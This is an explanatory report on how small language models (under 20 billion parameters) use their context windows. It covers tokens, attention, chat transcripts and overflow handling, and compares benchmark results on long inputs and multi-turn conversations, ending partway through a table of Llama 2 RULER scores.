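# Context-window limits and multi-turn failures in language models under 20 billion parameters

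## What are context windows, turns and small models?

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once, counting both the conversation so far and the reply it is writing. Text outside the window does not affect the reply. For models small enough to run on a laptop or a phone, the limit rose from about 4,000 tokens in 2023 to more than 260,000 in 2026. These models do not always use the longer window well, and some of their mistakes in conversation have little to do with its size.

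### Tokens, parameters and attention

Every model works from a fixed list of possible tokens. The list for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models has about 248,000 entries. Common English words usually have their own entry, while the software splits rarer ones into pieces, so a text has more tokens than words. As a rule of thumb, 1,000 tokens is about 750 English words.

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model's size is how many it has. The count in a model's name is usually approximate. For example, the "2B" in MiniCPM5-2B stands for two billion, but OpenBMB's model card *MiniCPM5-2B* lists 2,516,756,480 parameters. About a fifth of those belong to embeddings, the tables that translate between tokens and the lists of numbers the model computes with.

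Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Suppose a user writes "I'm allergic to peanuts. What can I put on noodles?" and the model has so far replied "Try a sauce made with". To choose the next token, the model forms a list of numbers for its current position (the query) and compares it with a list for each earlier token (the key). The better the match, the larger the weight that token gets, and the weights add up to one. The model then blends a third list from each token (the value) in proportion to these weights. It repeats this process through many successive layers. If all goes well, "allergic" and "peanuts" get enough weight to make "sesame" a more likely next word than "peanut".

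Matching alone takes little account of order. "Allergic to peanuts, not sesame" and "allergic to sesame, not peanuts" contain the same words but mean different things. Position encoding gives attention information about where tokens are relative to one another. It is also one reason why context windows are limited, since a model trained on texts up to a certain length has had no training on larger distances. Qwen3.5-4B has a window of 262,144 tokens as trained. For longer texts, Qwen recommends rescaling the position signal, which it says can extend the window to 1,010,000 tokens.

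The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the reply grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and reads them back at each step. In layers that attend to the whole text, the cache grows with every token, and a modest machine can run out of memory well before the text fills the context window.

### How a chat works

A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, and its parameters do not change as people use it. A chat looks continuous to the user because the surrounding software keeps a transcript and sends all of it to the model with each new message.

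In the sample code that Qwen publishes with Qwen3.5-4B, each call to the model includes a list of messages, labelled by who wrote them. On the first turn, the list may hold a single message. By the fourth, it holds seven: three earlier questions, three replies and the new question. The software joins them into one long sequence of tokens, with markers between the messages, which the model then continues. If the developer has written standing instructions (a system prompt), they go at the start and add to the sequence's length.

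Take a conversation that adds 500 tokens a turn, question and reply together. After *n* turns the transcript is 500*n* tokens long.

- A window of 4,096 tokens holds eight turns. The transcript then stands at 4,000 tokens, which leaves 96 for the ninth question and its answer.
- A window of 131,072 tokens holds 262 turns and overflows on the 263rd.
- A window of 262,144 tokens holds 524 turns and overflows on the 525th.

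At ten turns a day, the largest of these windows would take more than seven weeks to fill, and the smallest would fill before the first evening.

Resending also adds computation. At 500 tokens per turn, the model handles a total of 500 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns, or about 17 million by turn 262, although the two sides have exchanged only 131,000. Much of that work is repetition, so many services keep the cache from the previous turn and compute only what is new. Prices reflect this. *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines, the model's developer, charges $0.15 per million input tokens, but $0.015 when the tokens are already in the cache. Caching doesn't save space in the window, because a cached token takes up as much of it as a new one.

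Many small models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning counts against the window too. In its own benchmarks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that MiniCPM5-2B wrote about 19,000 tokens per task on a general test suite, 11,000 of them reasoning. That total is more than four times the window of a 2023 model, although a task may run over several calls. Qwen's sample code allows up to 81,920 tokens for one reply. Software that reserves that much of a 262,144-token window has 180,224 tokens left for everything else, and the conversation in the example would fill them after 360 turns instead of 524.

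Reasoning from earlier turns does not have to stay in the context, however. Google DeepMind's guidance in the model card *gemma-4-31B*, which covers the whole Gemma 4 family, is to keep only the final replies in the history and leave out earlier reasoning, except when the model is in the middle of using a tool. The "whole history" is therefore often only the visible part. When the reasoning is left out, the model can't see on the next turn any conclusion that it reached there but did not include in its reply.

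### What happens when the window is full

Software can handle overflow in several ways. One is to cut the oldest text, usually keeping the system prompt. In the 4,096-token example, the ninth turn then pushes out the first, and each later turn removes the next oldest. At turn 20, the window holds only turns 13 to 20. If the user mentioned the peanut allergy only in turn 1, that information is no longer in the model's input.

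Another policy is to cut the middle and keep the opening and the most recent exchanges. The allergy is kept, since people tend to state their main requirements early, but a decision from halfway through may be lost. The software can also refuse to go past the limit. It returns an error or stops the reply there, and the user has to shorten the text or start again. Refusal is the least convenient of these policies and the easiest to notice. After a silent cut, the model replies as fluently as before, and a user who cannot see what was sent to it may mistake the lapse for carelessness. Some software uses condensation instead, replacing the older text with a summary, which loses information in a different way.

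The context window may be smaller than the advertised limit, because whoever runs the model sets its size when starting it. Qwen suggests a smaller window if the machine runs out of memory, but advises keeping at least 128K tokens to leave room for the model's reasoning. (K here usually means 1,024, so 128K is 131,072.) Two people running the same model can therefore reach the limit at quite different points.

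### What counts as small

In this report, "small" means fewer than 20 billion parameters in total. This cutoff is a convention, but it roughly marks the limit of what ordinary hardware can hold. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a common release format, and 10 gigabytes at 4 bits, with some loss of precision. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) lists 4-bit sizes of roughly 6 gigabytes for the 9-billion-parameter model and 3 gigabytes for the 4-billion-parameter model, so both can fit on consumer laptops.

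The words "in total" are there because of mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through essentially all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 128 such experts and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on. It has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token, hence the "A4B" in its name.

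Developers quote both counts because the active count determines how much computation each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the model needs. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4 26B A4B as running almost as fast as a model with 4 billion parameters, but the software has to keep all the experts in memory because the next token may need any of them. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) counted six models from five laboratories with 3 to 4 billion active parameters by April 2026, a group that had not existed a year earlier. Classifying models by active count would include some in the small class that need several times the memory of others in it. The total is the safer basis for comparison, and by that measure Gemma 4 26B A4B is not small.

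Even a model's total parameter count depends on whether its embedding tables are included. The "E" in the names of the two smallest Gemma 4 models stands for "effective". E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters, or 5.1 billion with its embedding tables, and E4B has 4.5 billion, or 8 billion with them. The software only looks up entries in these tables, so they add to storage but hardly to computation. Both models are small by either count. The difference is larger for Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in December 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the language model has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, plus additional embeddings. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model lists 57 billion, and the additional embeddings probably account for much of the difference.

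### How windows have grown

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, all with a context window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words. Less than three years later, the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with under a billion parameters, had a window 64 times as long.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | 4,096 |
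| Qwen3.5 (0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B) | March 2026 | 0.8 to 9 billion | 262,144 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | by April 2026 | 5.1 and 8 billion | 128K |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | 12 billion | 256K |
| MiniCPM5-2B | September 2026 | 2.5 billion | 131,072 |

Within a family, larger models may have longer context windows, as in Gemma 4, but this pattern does not hold across families. The Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters has twice the window of Gemma 4 E4B, which is ten times larger. Newer models do not always have longer windows either. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* describes a model with 1.08 billion parameters and a window of 131,072 tokens. OpenBMB kept the same window for the larger model that followed, although Qwen had offered twice that length six months before.

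Developers have kept releasing small models since. Artificial Analysis compared MiniCPM5-2B with two other recent ones, Ling 3.0 Tiny and Granite 4.2. *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents five more, of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which the research institute Ai2 released on November 30. These are base models, which have not had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Some models not far above 20 billion parameters now have context windows of a million tokens, including Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model from November 2026, and Qwen4-35B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models that people can run on their own machines.

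### Three kinds of failure

An advertised context window is the amount of text a model accepts. Different faults in a chat can look much the same to the user. At least three can put peanuts in the noodle recipe, and they need different fixes.

The text may not have fit in the context window. If so, the software cut turn 1, which mentioned the allergy, and the model never received it. Whether this happens depends on the length of the text, the size of the window and how the software handles overflow. A larger window fixes the problem until it fills too.

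Alternatively, the allergy was still in the window, perhaps 90,000 tokens back among recipes and shopping lists, but the model's attention gave it too little weight. Google DeepMind's own results suggest that such lapses can be common. On a test called MRCR, which hides eight near-identical items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one, Gemma 4 12B averaged 43.4 percent at 128K tokens, half its window. E2B averaged 19.1 percent. Researchers therefore use the term "effective context length" for the longest input at which a model still scores above a stated threshold on a stated test. This length can be far shorter than the window.

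The remaining fault appears even in short conversations. Suppose the user asks for a noodle recipe, adds in the next message that it must be quick, and mentions a peanut allergy in the third. The transcript is only a few hundred tokens long, yet the model may keep the peanut sauce it proposed at the start. Qwen reports scores of 49.0 percent for Qwen3.5-4B and 54.5 percent for the 9-billion-parameter version on MultiChallenge, a test that uses conversations of at most ten turns. Some of the errors would no doubt also occur in a single message, so the scores do not isolate the effect of conversation. A shortage of space does not explain the errors, because ten turns of ordinary length take up about two percent of either model's context window.

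## How much of its context window can a small model use?

Finding out how much of its context window a model uses well takes testing, and the answer varies a great deal with the test. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a window of about 128,000 tokens, but with about 32,000 tokens of input it scored 87 percent on one test and 54 percent on another.

### How the tests work

The simplest test design is the needle in a haystack. Testers hide one sentence, the needle, in a long stretch of unrelated text and ask the model about it. They repeat this with longer texts and with the needle at different depths. For example, they might hide "The user is allergic to peanuts" in 100,000 tokens of recipes and ask "What is the user allergic to?" The question shares most of its words with the needle, so matching words is almost enough to find it. A request for a noodle recipe would be harder, because nothing in the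 request refers to the allergy. A model can pass a needle test and still fail to combine scattered details, according to *How to evaluate the "true" context length of your LLM using RULER*, a tutorial from Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers.

RULER, which researchers at NVIDIA published in 2024, goes further. It has 13 tasks in four groups:

- In the retrieval tasks, the text contains key–value pairs as needles. There may be several needles, several values for one key, or several questions at once.
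- In variable tracking, the text sets one variable to a number, and later statements copy it to others (X1 = 123, then X2 = X1, then X3 = X2). The model has to list every variable that holds the number.
- In the counting tasks, the model receives a long list of words and has to name the most frequent ones. No single passage contains the answer.
- In question answering, the paragraph with the answer sits among many irrelevant ones.

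Software generates the inputs, so testers can make them any length, and what the model learned in training helps it little. But much of the filler looks nothing like the needles, which makes it easier to ignore than the text in a real document. Averaging scores across tasks, as is usual, can also hide a complete failure on one of them. Weights & Biases ran four RULER tasks, with 25 items each, on GPT-5 mini, a closed OpenAI model of undisclosed size. Between 4K and 128K tokens, its score for picking out common words fell from 96 percent to zero, while its score for variable tracking fell only from 72 to 68 percent. The average across the four tasks at 128K was still 59 percent.

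MRCR, the test on which Gemma 4 did poorly, uses distractors that resemble the target. In the version OpenAI released, the eight items are replies to the same request, such as one for a poem about penguins, and the model has to reproduce a specific reply, such as the fifth. It therefore has to keep track of the order as well as find the topic. A model that found all eight poems and chose one at random would be right 12.5 percent of the time, not far below the 19.1 percent that Gemma 4 E2B averaged at 128K. MRCR requires little understanding of the text, though, and a wrong answer may come from miscounting or faulty copying.

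Other tests use material closer to ordinary work. HELMET covers seven kinds of task at up to 128K tokens, including question answering over retrieved passages. In one task, the model is given many labelled examples and has to label a new one. Many of the examples are redundant, so a model can overlook a lot of them and still answer correctly.

LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about documents, past dialogues, code and tables, with inputs from 8,000 to 2 million words. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The longest inputs are roughly 2.7 million tokens, ten times the window of Qwen3.5-4B. Testers have to cut them to fit, so a model may answer wrongly only because the relevant passage was removed.

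AA-LCR, from Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions that require reasoning across several documents. With so few questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about five points, so small differences between models mean little. Neither AA-LCR nor LongBench v2 presents the same question at several lengths, so a low score on either could be due to hard questions or long inputs.

Results on one kind of test don't carry over reliably to another. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models on inputs of up to 128K tokens. The models' rankings on retrieval and on understanding code were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). Someone choosing a model to work on a large program would therefore learn very little from its retrieval score.

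### Effective context length on RULER

RULER sets the threshold for effective context length at an average score of 85.6 percent over its 13 tasks, which is what the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored at 4K tokens, its whole window. To pass at 32K, a model has to do as well at that length as this 2023 model did at 4K. The choice of Llama 2 is a convention, and a different reference model would have given a different threshold.

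*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, May 2026) gives RULER scores for 16 models at three context lengths. The table shows nine small models whose windows cover all three lengths. Its last column applies the 85.6 percent threshold.

| Model | Window | Score at 4K | At 16K | At 32K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
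| Ministral 3 8B | 256K | 94.6 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 32K or more |
| Qwen3-8B | 32K | 94.8 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 32K or more |
| Qwen3-4B | 32K | 92.7 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 32K or more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 95.0 | 93.3 | 87.3 | 32K or more |
| Gemma 3 12B | 128K | 94.7 | 87.5 | 80.4 | 16K |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128K | 92.5 | 83.1 | 77.8 | 4K |
| Gemma 3 4B | 128K | 90.9 | 68.5 | 62.3 | 4K |
| EngGPT2-16B-A3B | 32K | 79.5 | 57.9 | 42.6 | under 4K |
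| Velvet-14B | 128K | 85.5 | 34.4 | 0.0 | under 4K |

Four of the nine models pass at every length. Qwen3-8B loses 3.8 points between 4K and 32K, and Llama 3.1 8B loses 7.7, which leaves it only 1.7 points above the threshold. The comparison stops at 32K, a quarter of Llama's window and an eighth of Ministral's, so both may have a longer effective length than the table shows. Gemma 3 12B passes at 16K and fails at 32K, so it drops below the threshold somewhere in between.

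Velvet-14B, from the Italian company Almawave, is the most extreme case. At 4K it missed the threshold by a tenth of a point, well within its standard error of 0.4, so calling its effective length "under 4K" is a technicality. But its score then fell sharply, to 34.4 percent at 16K and zero at 32K. Sassella and colleagues suggest that models with falls this steep may handle distant positions poorly, fail to retrieve across long spans or stop following instructions. However, a model that overlooked much of the text would probably still get a few answers right, so a score of zero on the whole benchmark may come from garbled output or a fault in how the software ran the model.

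The threshold also doesn't separate skill at the tasks from tolerance of length. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which at 21 billion parameters is just too large to count as small, scored 79.6 percent at 4K and 77.1 percent at 32K. It never meets the threshold, but its score fell less than that of any of the nine models in the table. A model's drop from its own 4K score is therefore also useful for judging how extra text affects it.

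Some of the lowest scores in the comparison occurred because the input did not fit in the model's window. Four other small models have windows of 4K to 16K, and the test software cut longer inputs to the maximum each could take. LLaMAntino-3-ANITA-8B, with an 8K window, scored 91.6 percent at 4K. An 8K window holds half of a 16K input and a quarter of a 32K one, and the model scored 48.2 and 28.5 percent at those lengths. Those scores are close to what it would get if it did as well as at 4K on the text it received and missed the rest, so its low score at 32K is almost no evidence of how well it uses its window.

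Sassella and colleagues produced the scores with a general testing package but did not run Llama 2 on it, so the threshold comes from a different set-up. A model that scores within a point or two of the threshold, such as Llama 3.1 8B at 32K, could fall on either side.

### Questions about documents

A test with more realistic questions gives less reassuring results than RULER. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) tested 35 open models on synthetic business-style documents. Software fills a database with invented facts and then writes the documents from templates, so the correct answers are known in advance and no model could have seen them in training. Some questions need one document, while others require counting, adding or comparing across many. A third group are trap questions about people or details that do not appear in the documents, so any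 specific answer must be made up.

At 32K tokens, Llama 3.1 8B answered 54.1 percent of questions correctly, compared with 87.3 percent on RULER at the same length. Qwen3-8B scored 66.0 percent, compared with 91.0 percent on RULER. Llama answered 67 percent of single-document questions correctly but only 34 percent of those that combined several documents, and it invented answers to 40 percent of the trap questions. Length may not be the cause of all these errors. Roig used no inputs shorter than 32K tokens, so we can't tell how many of them the models would also have made on a single page.

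The change between lengths is more informative. Twenty-six models took the test at both 32K and 128K, and the median loss was 10.4 points. Only six of them are small:

| Model | Correct at 32K | Correct at 128K | Traps with invented answers at 32K | At 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 25.9 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.7 | 31.0 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
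| Granite 4.0 H Micro | 38.4 | 30.9 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8 | 28.6 | 47.5 | 28.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 32.8 | 21.1 | 79.5 | 86.5 |

Qwen3 4B 2507, an updated version of Qwen3 4B, had the largest drop in score of the six models but still scored well above the others at 128K, so the size of a drop is a poor guide to which model to use. Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly, but Roig attributes this to noise because both of its scores are so low.

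Fabrication increased for 19 of the 26 models and decreased for seven. The small models were evenly split, and Llama 3.1 8B was among those that fabricated less, but its overall accuracy fell by ten points. Less fabrication isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model can achieve it by often replying that the documents don't contain the answer, and it will then also miss facts that are there.

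Llama also failed to finish some of its replies. At 128K tokens and a temperature of zero, where the software always chooses the most likely next token, about 14 percent of replies ran on until they hit the length limit, usually in a repeating loop. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes the choice more random, about 2 percent did. Setting the temperature to zero, the usual advice for factual work, can therefore lead to more unfinished replies on long inputs. The higher temperature helped Qwen3 4B 2507 less. At 200K tokens, about 13 percent of its replies failed to finish at a temperature of zero and 8 percent at 1.0. Its accuracy at that length was 51.5 percent.

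Part of the decline comes from harder questions. Longer inputs contain more documents, so questions that cover all of them require more searching and arithmetic. Roig found that scores fell most on these questions. Between 32K and 200K tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B, a much larger model, lost 32 points on them and about 11 on single-document questions. The decline therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length, though this hardly matters to someone with many documents, since more documents usually mean more work.

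### Which abilities fade first

Huang and colleagues designed ATLAS, a set of 6,438 items, to compare seven abilities at up to eight context lengths, from 8K to 1M tokens. A model's score for each ability is the area under its curve of accuracy against length, divided by the range of lengths. Wider intervals between lengths therefore count for more, and the interval from 64K to 128K has 53 percent of the weight in the 8K-to-128K score. Huang and colleagues then calculated how much of that score each model lost when they extended the range to 1M.

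Scores fell most on retrieval and question answering, where several models lost over 40 percent and a few lost more than 70 percent. They fell less on code understanding. Scores on the HELMET task, learning from labelled examples, sometimes barely changed. GLM-5, a large Chinese model, lost 81 percent of its question-answering score with its thinking mode off, but nothing on labelled examples.

Some of this pattern may again come from text that did not fit. When an input was longer than a model's window, the software removed the middle. This can delete the one passage needed to answer a retrieval question, whereas a model can still learn a task from thousands of labelled examples after the middle ones are removed. Truncation can't explain all of it, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has a window of about a million tokens and its retrieval score still fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while it still scored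 98.3 on labelled examples.

No open model in ATLAS has fewer than 20 billion parameters. The smallest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion in total and 3 billion active, and it ranked last of the 26 models on inputs up to 128K. When inputs extended to 1M, its average fell 37 percent on the basic tasks (retrieval, aggregation and multi-step reasoning), from 32.2 to 20.4, and 35 percent on the applied tasks, from 36.6 to 23.9. Neither group of tasks declined clearly less than the other in this model.

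The order in which abilities decline is therefore only a hypothesis for small models. It also describes the range from 128K to 1M tokens, and most of the small models in this section have windows of 128K or less. There is still reason to expect a similar order, because an answer that depends on one passage is more fragile than one supported throughout the text, whatever the model's size.

### A sudden collapse in Qwen2.5-7B?

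*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, January 2026) reported a sudden collapse in the performance of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with a stated context window of 128K tokens. A sudden collapse would call for a firm limit on context length, whereas a gradual decline would let users decide how much accuracy to give up for more text.

Wang and colleagues gave the model 1,000 reading questions, 500 from SQuAD, which has short passages, and 500 from NarrativeQA, which has whole stories. They scored the answers with F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 averaged 0.565 for inputs up to 40 percent of the window, fell from 0.556 to 0.302 between 40 and 50 percent, and stayed near 0.28 for longer inputs. They put the drop at 43.2 percent of the window and advise users to stay below 40 percent, or 51,200 tokens.

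The use of two datasets does not explain the drop, because NarrativeQA supplies everything from 20 percent of the window upwards, including the scores on both sides of the break. The SQuAD items mainly affect the baseline, which includes answers about short and probably easier passages. These items average about 1,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the window, although the paper also describes them as filling 5 to 10 percent.

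Length and difficulty are still hard to separate within NarrativeQA. Wang and colleagues left every story at its natural length, which they argue gives stronger evidence than cutting or padding the text. This avoids removing the passage with the answer, but it also means that the 50,000-token and 65,000-token items are different stories with different questions. NarrativeQA includes both film scripts and books, and books tend to be longer, so the kind of text may also change over the range in which scores fall. A cleaner test would keep the question and the relevant passage the same and vary only the amount of surrounding text.

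The exact figure of 43.2 percent is less trustworthy than the finding that performance drops. Wang and colleagues took the median of five detection methods, whose estimates ran from 41.8 to 45.0 percent. Four of these searched only between 30 and 60 percent of the window, and the fifth only between 35 and 55 percent, so none could have detected a break at 20 or 70 percent. The four also share filtering rules, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Before running any of the five methods, the researchers discarded every score of exactly 0 or 1, which removed the clearest failures and successes.

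Some of the drop could also come from how Wang and colleagues configured the model. Qwen2.5-7B handles 32,768 tokens by default and needs a rescaled position signal to reach 131,072. Roig left the Qwen2.5 models out of the 128K test because they do not support that length natively. Wang and colleagues report the temperature and random seed they used, but no setting for the rescaling.

They also predict the break from theory, assuming that the position signal repeats after about 62,800 tokens, or 49 percent of the window. They count the closeness of this figure to the measured break as support. But with Qwen's published settings for the model, the slowest part of the signal takes about five million tokens to repeat, so the match is probably a coincidence.

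Some other models also show sudden drops. Huang and colleagues found that GLM-4.7's overall score fell from 30.1 at 128K tokens to 7.0 at 256K, though they warn that results past 128K can reflect inputs that overflow the window as well as real weakness. Qwen2.5-7B may well have a real breaking point on long stories, and staying under 51,200 tokens is a reasonable precaution for that use. As a general limit for small models, 40 percent of the window would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Qwen3-8B scored 91 percent on RULER with its 32K window full, while Velvet-14B had lost more than half of its score by 16K, an eighth of its window.

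## Does a model with more parameters cope with longer text?

Within a model family, larger models usually cope better with longer text, although most of the gain can come at the smaller sizes. In the Qwen3.5 family, scores on one test of long documents rise steeply up to 4 billion parameters and slowly after that. Parameter count is a poor guide across families. Velvet-14B has nearly twice as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but did far worse on RULER. A larger model may also score higher on long inputs because it scores higher on everything, rather than because its scores drop less as the text grows.

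### Two families at several sizes

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences in data and training. Google DeepMind tested all five Gemma 4 models on MRCR with 128K tokens of input. The last column gives their scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of short exam questions.

| Gemma 4 model | Total parameters | Window | MRCR at 128K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5.1 billion | 128K | 19.1 | 60.0 |
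| E4B | 8 billion | 128K | 25.4 | 69.4 |
| 12B | 12 billion | 256K | 43.4 | 77.2 |
| 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 256K | 44.1 | 82.6 |
| 31B | 30.7 billion | 256K | 66.4 | 85.2 |

Among the four dense models, each larger model scores higher on MRCR. The 31B model has six times the parameters of E2B and scores more than three times as high. The mixture-of-experts model, 26B A4B, doesn't fit this pattern. It has twice the parameters of the 12B model but scores less than a point higher. Its count of 3.8 billion active parameters doesn't explain its score either, since it scores 19 points higher than E4B, which has 4.5 billion effective parameters and so does a similar amount of computation per token.

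On short exam questions, Gemma 4 26B A4B is within three points of the 31B model, but on the long-context benchmark MRCR it is 22 points behind. One possible reason is that a mixture-of-experts model has most of its parameters in the experts, which do not make its attention any larger. The 26B A4B has 30 layers, compared with 48 in the 12B model and 60 in the 31B. Similarly, the largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters, but only 15 of its layers attend to the whole text, one fewer than in the 27-billion-parameter version. Neither developer reports testing this explanation.

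The Gemma 4 models also have different context window sizes. A 128K-token input fills the window of E2B and E4B but only half the window of the others, so some of the 18-point gap between E4B and the 12B model may come from training on longer text.

Qwen tested its Qwen3.5 models on LongBench v2 and on AA-LCR, which Artificial Analysis (2025) designed around inputs of about 100,000 tokens. Mirai republished Qwen's results, including scores for the two smallest models, with a compressed version of the 2B model.

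| Qwen3.5 model | AA-LCR | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 4.7 | 26.1 |
| 2B | 25.6 | 38.7 |
| 4B | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| 9B | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| 27B | 66.1 | 60.6 |
| 35B-A3B | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| 122B-A10B | 66.9 | 60.2 |
| 397B-A17B | 68.7 | 63.2 |

On AA-LCR, the score rises 52 points from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, but only 12 more from 4 to 397 billion, a hundredfold increase. Because the test has only 100 questions, the gaps between the 4B and 9B models and between the 27B and 397B models could each be due to chance. The test still had room for higher scores. Qwen lists 74.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a revised version of the test, lists 88.7 percent for Kimi K3.

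LongBench v2 has five times as many questions, and scores on it rise more steadily with model size. The 4B model scores 13 points less than the largest, a gap too wide to be chance. The 0.8B model scores about what guessing would give, so it may get nothing useful from the documents, even though its context window is as long as the 9B model's.

The two tests give different results for mixture-of-experts models. On AA-LCR, Qwen's 35B-A3B model scores the same as the 4B dense model, close to what you would expect from its 3 billion active parameters. On LongBench v2, it scores within two points of the 27B dense model.

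### What thinking mode adds

Some published scores for the same model are much lower, probably because thinking mode was off. Qwen reports 63.0 percent for Qwen3.5-9B on AA-LCR, measured with thinking on. Design for Online's *Qwen*, a listing that uses Artificial Analysis data, gives the model 38 percent and does not state a mode. The listing also gives it 27.3 on Artificial Analysis' general index, while Artificial Analysis gives the thinking version 32, so the 38 percent almost certainly comes from the model without thinking. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* (2026), which also uses Artificial Analysis data, gives the thinking version 59 percent on AA-LCR, which agrees with Qwen's figure to within the test's margin of error.

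Dataconomy and Design for Online also list AA-LCR scores for other model sizes with and without thinking, so readers can see how much thinking helps each one.

| Qwen3.5 model | Without thinking | With thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 6.7 | 5.3 | −1.4 |
| 2B | 13.7 | 23.7 | +10.0 |
| 4B | 28.3 | 55.7 | +27.4 |
| 9B | 38 (mode inferred) | 59 | +21 |
| 35B-A3B | 55.3 | 62.7 | +7.4 |

Size matters much more when the models answer without thinking first. Without thinking, the 35B-A3B model scores nearly twice as high as the 4B model, but with thinking it leads by only seven points. Writing out reasoning probably helps because the model can copy facts from different documents into one place before combining them. But it has to find and copy those facts correctly, which may be why the 0.8B model gains nothing from thinking.

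Thinking adds a lot of text to a model's output. To run its whole index, which includes AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis needed about 260 million output tokens from the 9B model, 98 million from the 27B and 86 million from the 397B. Multiplying these counts by each model's active parameters (9, 27 and 17 billion) gives a rough measure of computation, which is 2,340 units for the 9B, 2,646 for the 27B and 1,462 for the 397B. By this measure, the 9B model used almost as much computation to generate its replies as the 27B, and more than the 397B. The estimate excludes the computation for reading the input, which can be most of the total when the documents are long. The 9B model still needs far less memory. Someone who turns thinking off to get faster answers can expect much worse results on long documents.

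### Newer small models against older large ones

Gemma 4 E2B scored 19.1 percent on MRCR, compared with 13.5 percent for Gemma 3 27B, a model from the previous generation with five times as many parameters. The comparison is uneven, because Google DeepMind labels the Gemma 3 result "no think", and the Gemma 4 models presumably had thinking on. With Qwen3.5, thinking alone added more than 20 points on some tests.

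Qwen's results include a fairer comparison with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an older 80-billion-parameter model that also reasons before it answers. It scored 51.7 percent on AA-LCR and 48.0 percent on LongBench v2, slightly below Qwen3.5-4B on both. The differences are small enough to be chance, but even a tie would mean that the newer model did as well with a twentieth of the parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, another reasoning model, had similar scores of 50.7 and 48.2 percent.

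A newer model can score much higher on long text without having more parameters. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B-2507 scored 32.0 percent on AA-LCR, and Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.0. That 25-point gain is twice what Qwen3.5 gains between 4 and 397 billion parameters. On LongBench v2, size made more difference, adding 13 points compared with 7 from the newer generation. Qwen ran these tests on its own models, so some caution is warranted, but an independent AA-LCR test of Qwen3.5-4B gave almost the same score, 55.7 percent.

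### Stronger, or less affected by length?

None of these scores shows how much a model loses as its input grows, because each model has only one score per test. The large gain from 2 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3.5 could come from better reasoning in general. The 2B model scored 22.9 percent and the 4B model 74.0 percent on problems from the February 2025 HMMT mathematics competition, which are only a few lines long. AA-LCR requires reasoning as well as reading, so a similar jump there is not surprising.

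Separating the two takes scores on the same test at several lengths. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, provide these for Llama 2 7B and 13B, which Meta trained on the same amount of text. Montgomery and colleagues used versions with windows of 8K to 128K, made from the original 4K models by context extension, which is further training on long documents with a rescaled position signal. They then ran all 13 RULER tasks, with 100 items per task at each length. These are the scores for the versions with 128K windows:

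| Input length | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 77.6 | 81.9 | 4.3 |
| 8K | 66.3 | 68.4 | 2.1 |
| 16K | 55.2 | 58.6 | 3.4 |
| 32K | 43.9 | 48.4 | 4.5 |
| 64K | 38.3 | 44.7 | 6.4 |
| 128K | 12.9 | 16.3 | 3.4 |

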